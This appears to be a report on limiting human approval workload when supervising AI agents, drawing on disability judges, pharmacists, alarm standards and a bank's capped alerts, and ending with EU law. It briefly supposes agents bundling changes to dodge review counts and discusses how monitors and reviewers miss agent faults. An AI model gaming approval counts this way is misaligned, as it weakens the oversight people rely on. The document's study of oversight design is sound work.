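fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each request waits 10 minutes, the result falls from 4 to 2.5, so the person should supervise two agents. Those two agents would then send at most 15 requests in five hours. Waiting time depends on the number of agents, so an organisation would have to measure it with a realistic number of agents working, not with a single agent.

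Air traffic control has a comparable number for each *sector*, the block of airspace that one controller or small team manages. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls it the Monitor Alert Parameter. The traditional rule is

alert value = average flight time through the sector in seconds ÷ 36, up to a maximum of 18 aircraft

A sector that flights cross in 6 minutes has an alert value of 10, and one that takes 10 minutes has a value of 17. A 12-minute crossing would give 20, but the value is capped below that. The rule effectively allows 36 seconds of a controller's time per flight, which leaves spare time only if a typical flight needs less.

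The value is a warning threshold that traffic can exceed. When the forecast for a sector is above it, traffic managers consider whether to delay flights, reroute them or add staff. If agents' plans show which approval requests are coming, an organisation could do the same, for example by pausing some agents before a queue forms.

A fixed allowance per flight works less well as a sector fills up, because controllers also have to keep aircraft apart. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs that could conflict, while 17 form 136. Someone who approves several agents' changes to the same live computer system has a similar problem, because each change has to be safe in combination with the others.

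## Limits on human decisions that have been tried

The law limits cervical screeners to 100 slides a day, while an air traffic sector's alert value only warns managers that controllers may soon have too much to do. Workload standards for public defenders set aside time for each case. Agencies and employers have also set workload figures for disability judges, pharmacists, plant operators and bank investigators. These figures mostly came from experience, negotiation or staffing budgets, so they are better evidence of how limits work in practice than of how many decisions a person can make well.

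### Disability judges

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people who are too disabled to work. If it refuses a claim, the claimant can ask for a hearing before one of its administrative law judges. The judge reads the file, usually hears from the claimant, and decides whether to award benefits.

In 2007 the agency's chief judge told each full-time judge to complete 500 to 700 cases a year, as part of a plan to clear a backlog. Decisions and dismissals both counted, but a second hearing in the same case earned no extra credit. The lower figure worked as a quota and the upper one as a loose cap, which judges could exceed with permission.

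GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) found no record of how SSA had chosen the range. SSA said it had looked at past data and consulted some regional managers, and its officials told GAO that most judges were already completing at least 500 cases. GAO calculated that only 34% did so in fiscal year 2005, 41% in 2006 and 43% in 2007. Those figures include judges who worked only part of the year, so the share among full-time judges was probably higher.

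The table converts SSA's numbers into daily ones. It assumes that a judge decides every case assigned and works 212 eight-hour days, the figures Montana's judicial workload study starts from. The ceilings are limits that SSA later placed on new cases.

| Cases a year | What the number was | Cases a day | Hours per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | Average completed in 2023 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 500 | Bottom of the expected range | 2.4 | 3.4 |
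| 700 | Top of the expected range | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 840 | Ceiling in 2014 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 960 | Ceiling in 2013 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,200 | Ceiling in 2012 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

The hours have to cover reading the file, holding the hearing, instructing the staff who write the decision, and correcting their draft.

The expectation stayed the same while the average file grew from 166 pages in fiscal year 2008 to 940 in 2020. If a page holds 200 words, reading the whole file at 238 words a minute would have taken 2.3 hours in 2008 and 13 hours in 2020. A careful judge may not need 13 hours, since many pages are duplicates or forms, but the time available is no longer close to enough for a full reading.

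Judges in three of GAO's discussion groups said they could not skim medical notes because a few sentences in hundreds of pages can affect the decision. SSA officials replied that many judges had found acceptable ways to review large files efficiently. GAO was studying productivity, not quality, so it did not test what judges miss when they use those methods.

The share of full-time judges who completed at least 500 cases ranged from 81% in 2019 to 18% in 2020, when the pandemic closed hearing offices. SSA attributed the high 2019 figure partly to hiring almost 700 people to write decisions. The number of cases a judge completes therefore depends on the whole office, and a change in it doesn't necessarily mean the judge is deciding cases faster or slower.

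Of the 54 judges who answered GAO's survey, 47 thought the expectation was too high. They have an obvious interest in a lower number, but other agencies seem to manage without a set number. The three agencies with the most such judges after SSA set no individual productivity quotas. One of them, the Department of Labor, told GAO that its cases varied too much for individual targets to be realistic.

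According to GAO, SSA officials still considered an annual count of 500 to 700 reasonable in August 2024, though they accepted that it had not come from a formal analysis. A 2022 agreement with the judges' union limits how many potentially complex cases, such as those with very large files, the agency can schedule for a judge in one day without the judge's approval. Because this limit takes account of file size, it is closer to a limit on minutes than an annual count is.

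### Ceilings on new cases

Some judges decided far more than 700 cases a year. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) describes one who awarded benefits 10,674 times between fiscal years 2007 and 2013. If that judge worked throughout the period, this is about seven awards per working day, not counting refusals and dismissals.

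In fiscal year 2012, managers limited each judge to 1,200 new cases a year, then lowered the limit to 960 in 2013 and 840 in 2014. According to SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), the limits were meant to keep judges from deciding too many cases. They equal exactly 100, 80 and 70 cases a month, which suggests that managers picked round numbers rather than measuring when decisions got worse. Even the lowest limit was 20% above the top of the expected range.

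The 2014 audit offers some evidence about quality. The inspector general identified 44 judges who, in each of at least two years, completed at least 700 cases and awarded benefits in at least 85% of their decisions. SSA reviewers had checked a random sample of awards from 2011 before payment began. In that sample, they sent 17% of all judges' awards back for a new decision, but 32% of the awards by these 44.

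An award that was sent back was not necessarily wrong. Judges later refused or dismissed 27% of the returned cases from the 44 judges, and 23% of those from all judges. This means that about 9% of the sampled awards by the 44 were eventually refused or dismissed, compared with 4% for all judges.

We can't use this difference to measure how much harm came from volume, because the inspector general selected judges for both high volume and high award rates. A judge who awards benefits very readily will make more unsupported awards at any speed. Awards also take less time than refusals, which need full reasons in case the claimant appeals, so generosity could cause both the high volume and the errors. It's also possible that judges in a hurry award benefits more often because awards are quicker.

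Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with judges who completed as many cases but awarded benefits at an ordinary rate. In the inspector general's figures for 2023, the 12 judges with the lowest award rates generally decided fewer cases than their colleagues, but the 12 with the highest rates did not generally decide more, so these figures don't settle the matter either.

The effect of the ceilings is just as hard to isolate. The number of judges who met both audit criteria fell from 32 in 2009 to 20 in 2011, before the first ceiling, and then to 7 in 2013. A ceiling of 1,200 would not have stopped anyone from completing 700. In the same period, SSA began checking random awards before paying them, built a system to flag unusual judges, and gave judges a tool to compare themselves with their peers. By October 2014, 18 of the 44 judges had left the agency.

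Judges across the agency also slowed down, from 2.42 completed cases a day in 2011 to 1.90 in 2016. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Factors Related to Decreased Administrative Law Judge Productivity* (2017) attributes this partly to closer reading, after a fraud case in West Virginia alarmed judges and the agency emphasized quality more. But judges had fewer support staff and more medical evidence to read, and they were denying more claims.

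Meanwhile, the number of people waiting for a decision grew from about 705,000 to more than 1.1 million, and the average time per case rose from 426 days to 543. Delay also harms applicants, and GAO had earlier found that 1.2% of those who appealed between 2008 and 2019 died before receiving a final decision.

By 2023 judges completed an average of 301 cases, and SSA applied neither a minimum nor a maximum. SSA officials told GAO that they had too few cases to fill the judges' schedules, so the average reflects how much work arrived rather than the pace at which judges do their best work.

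### Pharmacists

A pharmacist who checks a prescription before the patient gets the medicine is giving something close to a reserved approval. Japan's health ministry requires a pharmacy to have one pharmacist for every 40 prescriptions it handles on an average day, with those from eye, ear-nose-and-throat and dental clinics each counting as two-thirds of a prescription. A pharmacist who spends eight hours on 40 prescriptions has 12 minutes for each.

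The rule sets staffing levels but doesn't limit how many prescriptions a pharmacist handles in a day. A pharmacy that averages 40 prescriptions a day can employ one pharmacist, who may handle 70 on a Monday and 20 on a Thursday.

A government panel discussed the rule in April 2021, in the same session as a proposal to let pharmacies outsource dispensing, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *第12回 医療・介護ワーキング・グループ 議事概要* (2021). In June 2022 the cabinet told the ministry to work out what revising the rule would involve. The cabinet argued in its regulatory reform plan that machines had made dispensing safer and more efficient, and that pharmacists should concentrate on work with patients.

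Whether machines justify a higher limit depends on which part of the work they do. A health ministry presentation, *医療安全を前提とした対物業務の効率化について* (2022), divides the work on a prescription into seven steps, including analysing the prescription, preparing the medicines, making a final check and advising the patient. If preparation took 6 of the 12 minutes and a machine cut it to 2, a pharmacist could handle 60 prescriptions in eight hours without spending less time on the other steps. With a limit of 80, the time for those steps would fall from 6 minutes to 4.

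Since July 1996, North Carolina's pharmacy board has forbidden pharmacists to dispense prescriptions at a rate that endangers the public, and pharmacies to let them do so, according to Carolina Journal's *Court rules on pharmacist hours*. The board later chose 150 prescriptions a day as the level that would draw its attention.

The online forum discussion *Varying state rules and laws* quotes the board on where the 150 came from. Experts at a conference in November 1996 had put safe dispensing at no more than 10 to 20 prescriptions an hour, and at those rates 150 prescriptions take 7.5 to 15 hours. A vice president of a national chain said its standard was five minutes per prescription for the technical tasks alone, or 12.5 hours for 150. Technicians can do some of that work, but 150 hardly looks cautious by these figures.

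Filling more than 150 prescriptions in a day does not in itself break a rule in North Carolina, but if a pharmacist makes an error on such a day, the employer is equally liable, according to Relias Media's *State boards address errors*. Drug Topics' *North Carolina court upholds pharmacy board power* (2004) reports that the state's appeals court upheld the board's power to discipline both pharmacists and pharmacies for such errors. In *North Carolina Board of Pharmacy v. The Rules Review Commission* (2006), the state's supreme court confirmed that the board could also limit how many hours a pharmacist works without a break.

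Shared liability gives the employer, who controls staffing, a reason to keep workloads down, but it works only if someone notices errors. A pharmacy that expects most errors to go unnoticed might decide that an occasional penalty costs less than hiring another pharmacist.

Japan's limit of 40 prescriptions and North Carolina's limit of 150 use different units. One Japanese prescription can list several medicines, while American pharmacies usually count each medicine as a separate prescription. If the average Japanese prescription listed 3.75 medicines, the two limits would allow the same amount of dispensing. Anyone who borrows a limit from another organisation needs to check what that organisation counts as one decision.

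### Errors and orders per shift

Neither number came from a study of errors, but one American hospital has examined how errors vary with workload. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (Gorbach, 2013) analysed a year of records from 50 pharmacists who checked 1,887,751 medication orders. Staff reported 92 errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. The rate was higher when pharmacists checked more orders per shift (p = .007).

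Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (2015) gives the error rates as 2.58 for shifts with 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 for 201 to 400, and 11.11 for more than 400. It labels these as errors per 100 shifts, probably by mistake. Even at 200 orders per shift, 2.58 errors per 100 shifts would be 12.9 per 100,000 orders, well above the overall rate of 4.87.

The figures are probably errors per 100,000 orders. If so, each order was about four times as likely to involve a reported error on the busiest shifts as on the quietest ones listed. If they are errors per shift instead, much of the rise would reflect the larger number of orders, as in the radiology shifts discussed earlier.

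The study has other weaknesses. Staff reported errors voluntarily, so the 92 errors include only those that someone noticed and chose to report. Busy shifts may also have had sicker patients or more complicated orders, and the error rate differed between day, evening and night shifts. The records don't include the number of bad orders the pharmacists stopped, so they don't provide a hit rate.

In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey of Nebraska pharmacists, a third said they had been involved in an error in the previous six months, and respondents blamed workload for most of the problems they described. This is weaker evidence than the hospital's records, because people who have made a mistake have a reason to blame how busy they were.

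### Alarms in control rooms

Operators of refineries, power stations and pipelines respond to alarms when a temperature, pressure or flow goes out of range. Computer control made alarms almost free to add, and some plants added thousands. Two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, responded to such problems with a guide, EEMUA 191, first published in 1999. For normal operation, it rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, adopted similar figures in 2009. It treats about 150 alarms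 a day as acceptable for one operator's position and about 300 as the maximum manageable. Those totals cover 24 hours, so several people share them across shifts.

These benchmarks came mainly from the experience of people who ran and designed plants. Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested them in simulations of pipeline control. Participants coped about as well with ten alarms in ten minutes as with one, but did worse with around 20. The guideline therefore seems to include a wide margin, at least for short periods.

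A margin is sensible because alarms interrupt an operator who is also running the plant. If each alarm takes three minutes, one every ten minutes fills 30% of the operator's time and leaves the rest for other work and sudden bursts of alarms. Both documents also address alarm floods, because a daily average can hide them. A plant with 100 alarms in ten minutes and none for the rest of the day would still meet the target of 150.

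One alarm every ten minutes comes to 30 in five hours, but this doesn't mean a person can review 30 consequential decisions. Responding to an alarm may only require adjusting a valve, and the benchmark never measured how accurately people judge.

Plants usually meet the target by removing alarms rather than adding operators. Engineers ask what the operator should do in response to each alarm, and delete or change those that need no response. Done well, this spares operators much useless work. The danger is that someone starts with the target and deletes alarms until the plant meets it.

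### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, limited how many warnings of possible money laundering its staff had to review. Its software ran 22 searches for suspicious transactions, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six searches that produced the most, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. The bank kept the caps until 2014 because they let it employ fewer people. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators.

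One employee's notes recorded that the number of alerts staff worked on at U.S. Bank was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". The bank had started with the review time available and adjusted the number of cases to fit, as any organisation that sets a daily cap does. How the organisation handles cases above the cap is what matters, and at U.S. Bank nobody looked at them.

The bank had good evidence that this was a mistake. From 2007 its staff regularly investigated a sample of transactions that had fallen just below the cut-off. In November 2011 they concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. By comparison, the community bank in GAO's example filed one report for about every 780 alerts. The two banks may have counted alerts differently, but a cut-off is clearly too high when half of the cases just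 below it deserve a report.

Some employees wanted to lower the cut-off. The bank stopped the tests instead, in April 2012.

Other practices kept more cases away from investigators. After an account triggered an alert, it could not trigger another from the same system of searches for 90 days, however suspicious its activity. A review of three searches found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been worth investigating. In June 2013 the bank found that more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, had triggered alerts for wire transfers, but staff had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

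When the bank went back over transactions, mostly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on alerts it had suppressed, covering more than $318 million. FinCEN announced a penalty of $185 million in February 2018, and the OCC (2018), the federal regulator of national banks, announced one of $75 million.

### What happens above the limit

The caps may have given U.S. Bank's investigators more time for each alert they received, although the head of the programme described the staff in 2009 as "stretched dangerously thin". Even perfect investigations would not have solved the problem:

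share of bad cases caught = share of bad cases that reach a reviewer × reviewer's hit rate

If the caps kept half of the bad cases from reaching anyone, investigators who caught 90% of the bad cases they saw would catch 45% of the total. Removing the caps without hiring anyone might have been no better. Investigators would have had twice as many alerts and half the time for each, and if they then caught only 45% of the bad cases, the result would be the same. The bank needed more investigators, or a better way to choose which alerts they saw.

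The effect of limiting how many cases one person approves depends on whether the remaining cases have to wait or go to someone else. A laboratory whose screener has reached 100 slides must find another screener or leave the next slide until the following day. When disability judges slowed down, their remaining cases appeared in the agency's published backlog, and claimants complained to Congress about the delay. U.S. Bank's unexamined transactions had already gone through, so no queue grew and no customer was waiting for an answer.

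Reserved approvals should behave like the slides, unless the software automatically approves requests once reviewers reach the cap, or managers shorten the queue by raising the payment amount that requires approval. Either change would keep every reviewer within the cap but let more payments go out unexamined. Sampling payments just below the new amount, as U.S. Bank's staff did until 2012, would show how many of them a reviewer should have stopped.

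## Setting and testing a cap on reserved approvals

An organisation that wants to cap reserved approvals is better off calculating and testing its own limit than borrowing one from another field. One way to do this takes seven steps:

1. Sort decisions into classes that need similar amounts of time, using facts available before anyone reads them, such as the type of request or the amount of money.
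2. Decide what material reviewers will see, and estimate the required time for each class with that material. Include time for questions and refusals.
3. Count the minutes each reviewer has for review after breaks, meetings and other work.
4. Leave some of those minutes free on an average day.
5. Set the cap in minutes, so that a complex decision uses up more of it than a routine one.
6. Measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate while reviewers work at that load.
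7. If the results fall short of the quality floor, change the required times or the cap, and measure again.

The first five steps produce a cap that looks reasonable, but only the sixth can show whether reviewers catch enough bad decisions under it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's AI agents submit three classes of decision, and each reviewer has five hours a day for review. The company plans to fill 75% of that time, or 225 minutes, on an average day. All the figures are illustrative.

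| Class | Required minutes | One way to fill 225 minutes | Daily demand | Minutes needed for the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 45 | 2 | 10 | 450 |
| Standard | 12 | 8 | 60 | 720 |
| Routine | 3 | 13 | 200 | 600 |
| Total | | 23 | 270 | 1,770 |

The same 225 minutes are enough for either 5 complex decisions or 75 routine ones. Meeting the whole demand takes 1,770 minutes, and 1,770 ÷ 225 is 7.9, so the company needs eight reviewers.

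The 225 minutes is a plan for an average day and would make a poor cap. If nobody could exceed it, eight reviewers would have 1,800 minutes for 1,770 minutes of work, and a long backlog would build up at 98% utilisation. A cap of 300 minutes gives the team 2,400 minutes and lowers average utilisation to 74%. Each reviewer then has about 75 minutes in reserve for a busy day or an unexpectedly difficult contract.

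The five-hour cap should apply to required time as well as actual time. If only actual time counted, a reviewer who rushed through routine decisions at one minute each could complete 300 before reaching the cap. Counting the required three minutes for each decision limits that reviewer to 100. A reviewer whose cases all take longer than expected should stop after five hours of actual time, even if some of the day's work remains.

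If decisions need twice as much time as estimated, the demand is 3,540 minutes and the company needs 16 reviewers. Each reviewer would then handle an average of one complex, four standard and six routine decisions a day. If the company kept only eight reviewers and used all 2,400 of their minutes, each decision would get about two-thirds of the time it needs.

Errors in estimated review time can matter most for the quickest class of decisions. Doubling the time for routine decisions from 3 minutes to 6 adds 600 minutes a day, while doubling it for complex ones adds 450.

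### Measuring the hit rate with seeded cases

Asking reviewers whether they have enough time is a poor test of the cap. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing faults that produced no visible error. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

Seeded cases measure the hit rate directly. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses. The number needed depends on the margin of error:

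seeded cases = 1.96² × hit rate × (1 − hit rate) ÷ margin²

Measuring a hit rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 62 cases (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01). A reviewer who gets one case each working day will need about three months to complete them. A margin of 5 points takes 246 cases, or about a year.

Even 62 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer who catches 50 of them has a measured hit rate of 81%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 89%. The reviewer would have to catch at least 56 to show with the same confidence that the true rate is above a floor of 80%.

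Pooling results across the team is much faster, since eight reviewers who each get one seeded case a day reach 62 cases in eight working days. But a team average can hide a weak reviewer, as when seven people score 86% and one scores 40%, for an average of 80%. Pooled results for standard decisions are also weak evidence of how well the team reviews complex ones.

Seeded cases use up review time. One standard case a day for each of the eight reviewers adds 96 minutes, raising the daily total to 1,866 minutes. The company would need a ninth reviewer or have to accept 78% utilisation. Complex decisions take longer to test, because 62 seeded contracts at 45 minutes each take 2,790 minutes, more than 12 days of one person's planned review time.

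The company also has to make sure that a seeded payment never goes out, even if the reviewer approves it. Adding one seeded case to 23 real decisions may make bad decisions several times as common as usual, so the measured hit rate may be somewhat too high.

### Blind second review

Seeded faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Blind second review avoids this problem by using real decisions. A second person, who doesn't know what the first decided, reviews a random sample of them and takes as much time as needed. Reid and colleagues recommend something similar, comparing unhurried judgements of past cases with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

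Reviewing a sample of decisions again takes a lot of work when bad decisions are rare. If 1% are bad, a sample has to include about 6,200 decisions to contain 62 bad ones. At 12 minutes each, the second review would take 74,400 minutes, or all the planned time of eight reviewers for 41 days.

Second reviewers also miss bad decisions, which makes the first reviewers look better than they are. If the first reviewers stop 80 of 100 bad decisions and the second reviewers find half of the other 20, the company knows of only 90 bad decisions and calculates a hit rate of 89% instead of 80%.

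Some disagreements are differences of opinion. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People might agree more or less often than these simulated reviewers, but a company should still write down what makes a decision bad before it counts disagreements as misses.

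Second review is more practical for measuring false alarms. Reviewers refuse far fewer decisions than they approve, so the company can check a large share of the refusals and find out how many good decisions reviewers are stopping.

### When the hit rate is too low

Suppose reviewers catch only 65% of the seeded cases in the standard class. A lower cap will help only if they miss the rest because they lack time. To find out, the company could randomly assign each reviewer 12 minutes per decision in some weeks and 18 in others.

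The company needs about 135 seeded cases at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 80%. At eight cases a day, that takes about seven weeks. It may take longer, because the formula treats every case as independent, but one person's results tend to resemble each other.

If 18 minutes does raise the hit rate to 80%, demand becomes 2,130 minutes and the company needs ten reviewers. If the extra time makes no difference, reviewers are more likely to be missing bad decisions because of the material they see or because bad decisions are rare, and a lower cap would mainly cause delay.

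Other figures give an earlier warning. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking approvals per hour, time spent on each request, the age of the queue, and how often reviewers override the system or escalate a case. These figures don't measure accuracy, but if the time spent on each request suddenly falls, the company should find out why before the next seeded results arrive.

### What to do with decisions above the cap

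An organisation needs a rule for work that exceeds the cap, or reviewers and managers will improvise one on the busiest days.

| Rule | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The decision waits | Delay | Short bursts that spare time can clear |
| The system refuses it | Sound decisions blocked | Actions that would be useless or risky if late |
| The organisation adds reviewers | Salaries and training | Lasting growth in demand |
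| The organisation narrows the reserved class | No human approval for the decisions removed | Routine, reversible decisions with clear rules |

Letting work wait is fine when the excess is temporary. If 2,600 minutes of work arrive on one day, the eight reviewers in the example finish all but 200 minutes of it and can clear the rest the next day. But the backlog keeps growing if that much arrives every day.

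Delay can also do more harm than a hasty approval. Suppose 1% of payments are bad and each bad one costs $50,000. A proper review tomorrow would catch 80% of the bad payments, while a hurried one today would catch 20%. Waiting would then save an average of $300 per payment (0.01 × 0.6 × $50,000), so it is worthwhile only if a day's delay costs less than that.

An urgent security fix might well fail this test. For official proceedings where delay does harm, Naito proposes exemptions or priority lanes, with the formal type of proceeding determining which cases qualify. A company could do the same for security fixes. If submitters could enter the lane just by calling a request urgent, it would soon be as crowded as the ordinary queue.

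Automatic refusal prevents unreviewed decisions from taking effect, but an agent can resubmit a refused request immediately, so the company has to limit resubmissions. If the number of requests keeps growing, the best solution is to add reviewers if the company can afford them, though hiring takes time and the company has to test new reviewers to learn their hit rates.

Narrowing the reserved class can save the most reviewer time. Without the 200 routine decisions, demand in the example falls to 1,170 minutes, which takes six reviewers instead of eight. The company should then stop describing those decisions as human-approved.

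The choice of AI system also affects the demand for human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For every 1,000 standard decisions, that difference would mean 96 more reviews, or 1,152 more minutes of review time.

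### The Flow-by-Flow proposal

Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* proposes an explicit cap on review time for institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices and journals. An office might limit its examiners' combined review time to 100 hours a week. To choose the number, it would plot error rates against daily workload for each type of task and set the cap safely below the point where errors begin to rise. It would later plant errors in the work under review to check whether the cap still worked.

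The cap applies to hours actually spent, and unfinished work carries over to the next week. If the office underestimates how long submissions will take, reviewers finish fewer of them but don't work longer.

To stop the queue from growing, Naito would also limit what enters it. Each verified person could submit a certain number of items per period. Software would score each submission on features it can count, without judging the content:

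score = product, over all features, of max(1, count ÷ median count)^weight

If every weight is 1, a patent application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Anyone who exceeded the personal allowance or the score threshold would have to give up time, for example by waiting at an office for two hours multiplied by how far the score exceeds the threshold. Naito offers the waiting rule only to show that such a scheme is possible and does not recommend it as it stands, partly because it would burden disabled people and those who live far away.

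Nobody has tried the full scheme. In Naito's simulation, it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone, but Naito assumed the ranges for the main inputs. The advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to beat the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might do so in one or two. The limit on submissions and the cap on review time are the more durable parts.

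A company knows which team runs each agent, so it could use a simpler version and give every team a weekly allowance of review minutes. A team that had used up its allowance by Wednesday would have to choose which requests could wait. This gives teams a reason to filter out weak proposals before anyone else reads them.

### Slowing the agents or approving policies

If reviewers can't keep up, a company can slow its agents to the pace of human review, or have people approve general policies and look only at the exceptions.

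Naito argues for limiting incoming work in patent examination, courts and journals, because hiring can't keep up with compound growth and a person still has to vouch for any AI system that checks another. Reid and colleagues also favour slowing the system when reviewers are overloaded. In the worked example, a company with only five reviewers would have 1,125 planned minutes a day, so its agents would have to submit work at about 64% of their current rate.

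A proposal that can't take effect without approval gains little by arriving early, and it may be out of date by the time someone reads it. This weakens the objection that a cap gives up speed, which is much of what the company is paying for. An agent could use the time to run more tests or collect evidence that makes the review shorter. People also already intervene often. In a study of 86 deployed systems cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

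*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues for policies and exceptions, where people declare in advance what an agent may do and routine work within those limits proceeds without approval. The system pauses for certain predefined actions, or when it detects something unusual such as mounting costs. One reason for this approach is that frequent or rushed requests can make review worse. Turan's simulation gives this some support, because sending every action to a tiring reviewer let more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them. Reid and colleagues raise the related possibility that agents could submit their plans for approval.

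If a policy covering the 200 routine decisions takes ten hours to write and approve, it saves that much review time in a single day. However, a flaw in the policy could affect 200 decisions a day, so the policy itself needs careful review and an expiry date.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the decisions the policy allows. Ten checks a day would take 30 minutes. If 30 days of checks found nothing wrong in 300 decisions, the share of bad ones could still be as high as 1% (roughly 3 ÷ 300, at 95% confidence). That would be 60 bad decisions out of 6,000, even if the reviewers never miss anything.

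The better approach depends largely on whether software can recognise an exception. Turan tested a risk-scoring system on actions chosen to be difficult, and it could stop every dangerous action only by also stopping nearly every safe one. Policies therefore suit decisions that plain facts can settle, such as a small payment to a known supplier whose bank details haven't changed. Slowing the agents makes more sense for decisions whose danger becomes clear only when someone reads them.

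### How people get around a cap

Managers may come to treat a cap as a target, because a reviewer with 75 spare minutes looks underused and it is tempting to give them more work. Managers are less likely to do this if the company judges them on the team's hit rate as well as its output, and treats constant use of the spare time as a sign that the team is too small.

Submitters and managers can also change how decisions are counted:

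- Splitting: a team divides a $90,000 purchase into three orders of $30,000 to stay below a $50,000 approval threshold. Adding up related orders over a month would reveal this.
- Bundling: an agent puts ten changes to a live computer system into one request, which then counts as 12 minutes of work instead of 120. The company can count each change separately.
- Relabelling: a manager moves the ten complex contracts into the standard class. Demand falls by 330 minutes a day and the company appears to need seven reviewers instead of eight, though the contracts are the same. Someone outside the team should check the classification of a random sample.

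Patent applicants have responded to counting rules in similar ways. Naito reports that after the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where applicants pay for claims but effectively not for length, descriptions of inventions have grown longer for two decades. AI makes this kind of rewriting much easier, so a company should expect to change its counting rules regularly.

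A cap on actual review time partly protects against bundling. A reviewer who opens the request with ten changes will reach the cap sooner, and the extra work will show up as a longer queue. The cap does not protect against splitting, because the smaller orders never reach a reviewer.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but sets no limit on how many decisions a person may review. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

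The article sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule doesn't set how long they should take.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It leaves them free to organise their own resources. A regulator could argue that someone with 1,000 decisions a day lacks the necessary support, but would have no official caseload figure to compare that with.

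These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Union regulation of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the applicable date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that pays suppliers or edits code may not count as high-risk.

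More detailed guidance could still address workload. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both articles, and European standards bodies are writing technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. By October 2026, those bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

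A separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. One of its aims is human oversight of algorithmic management. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*.
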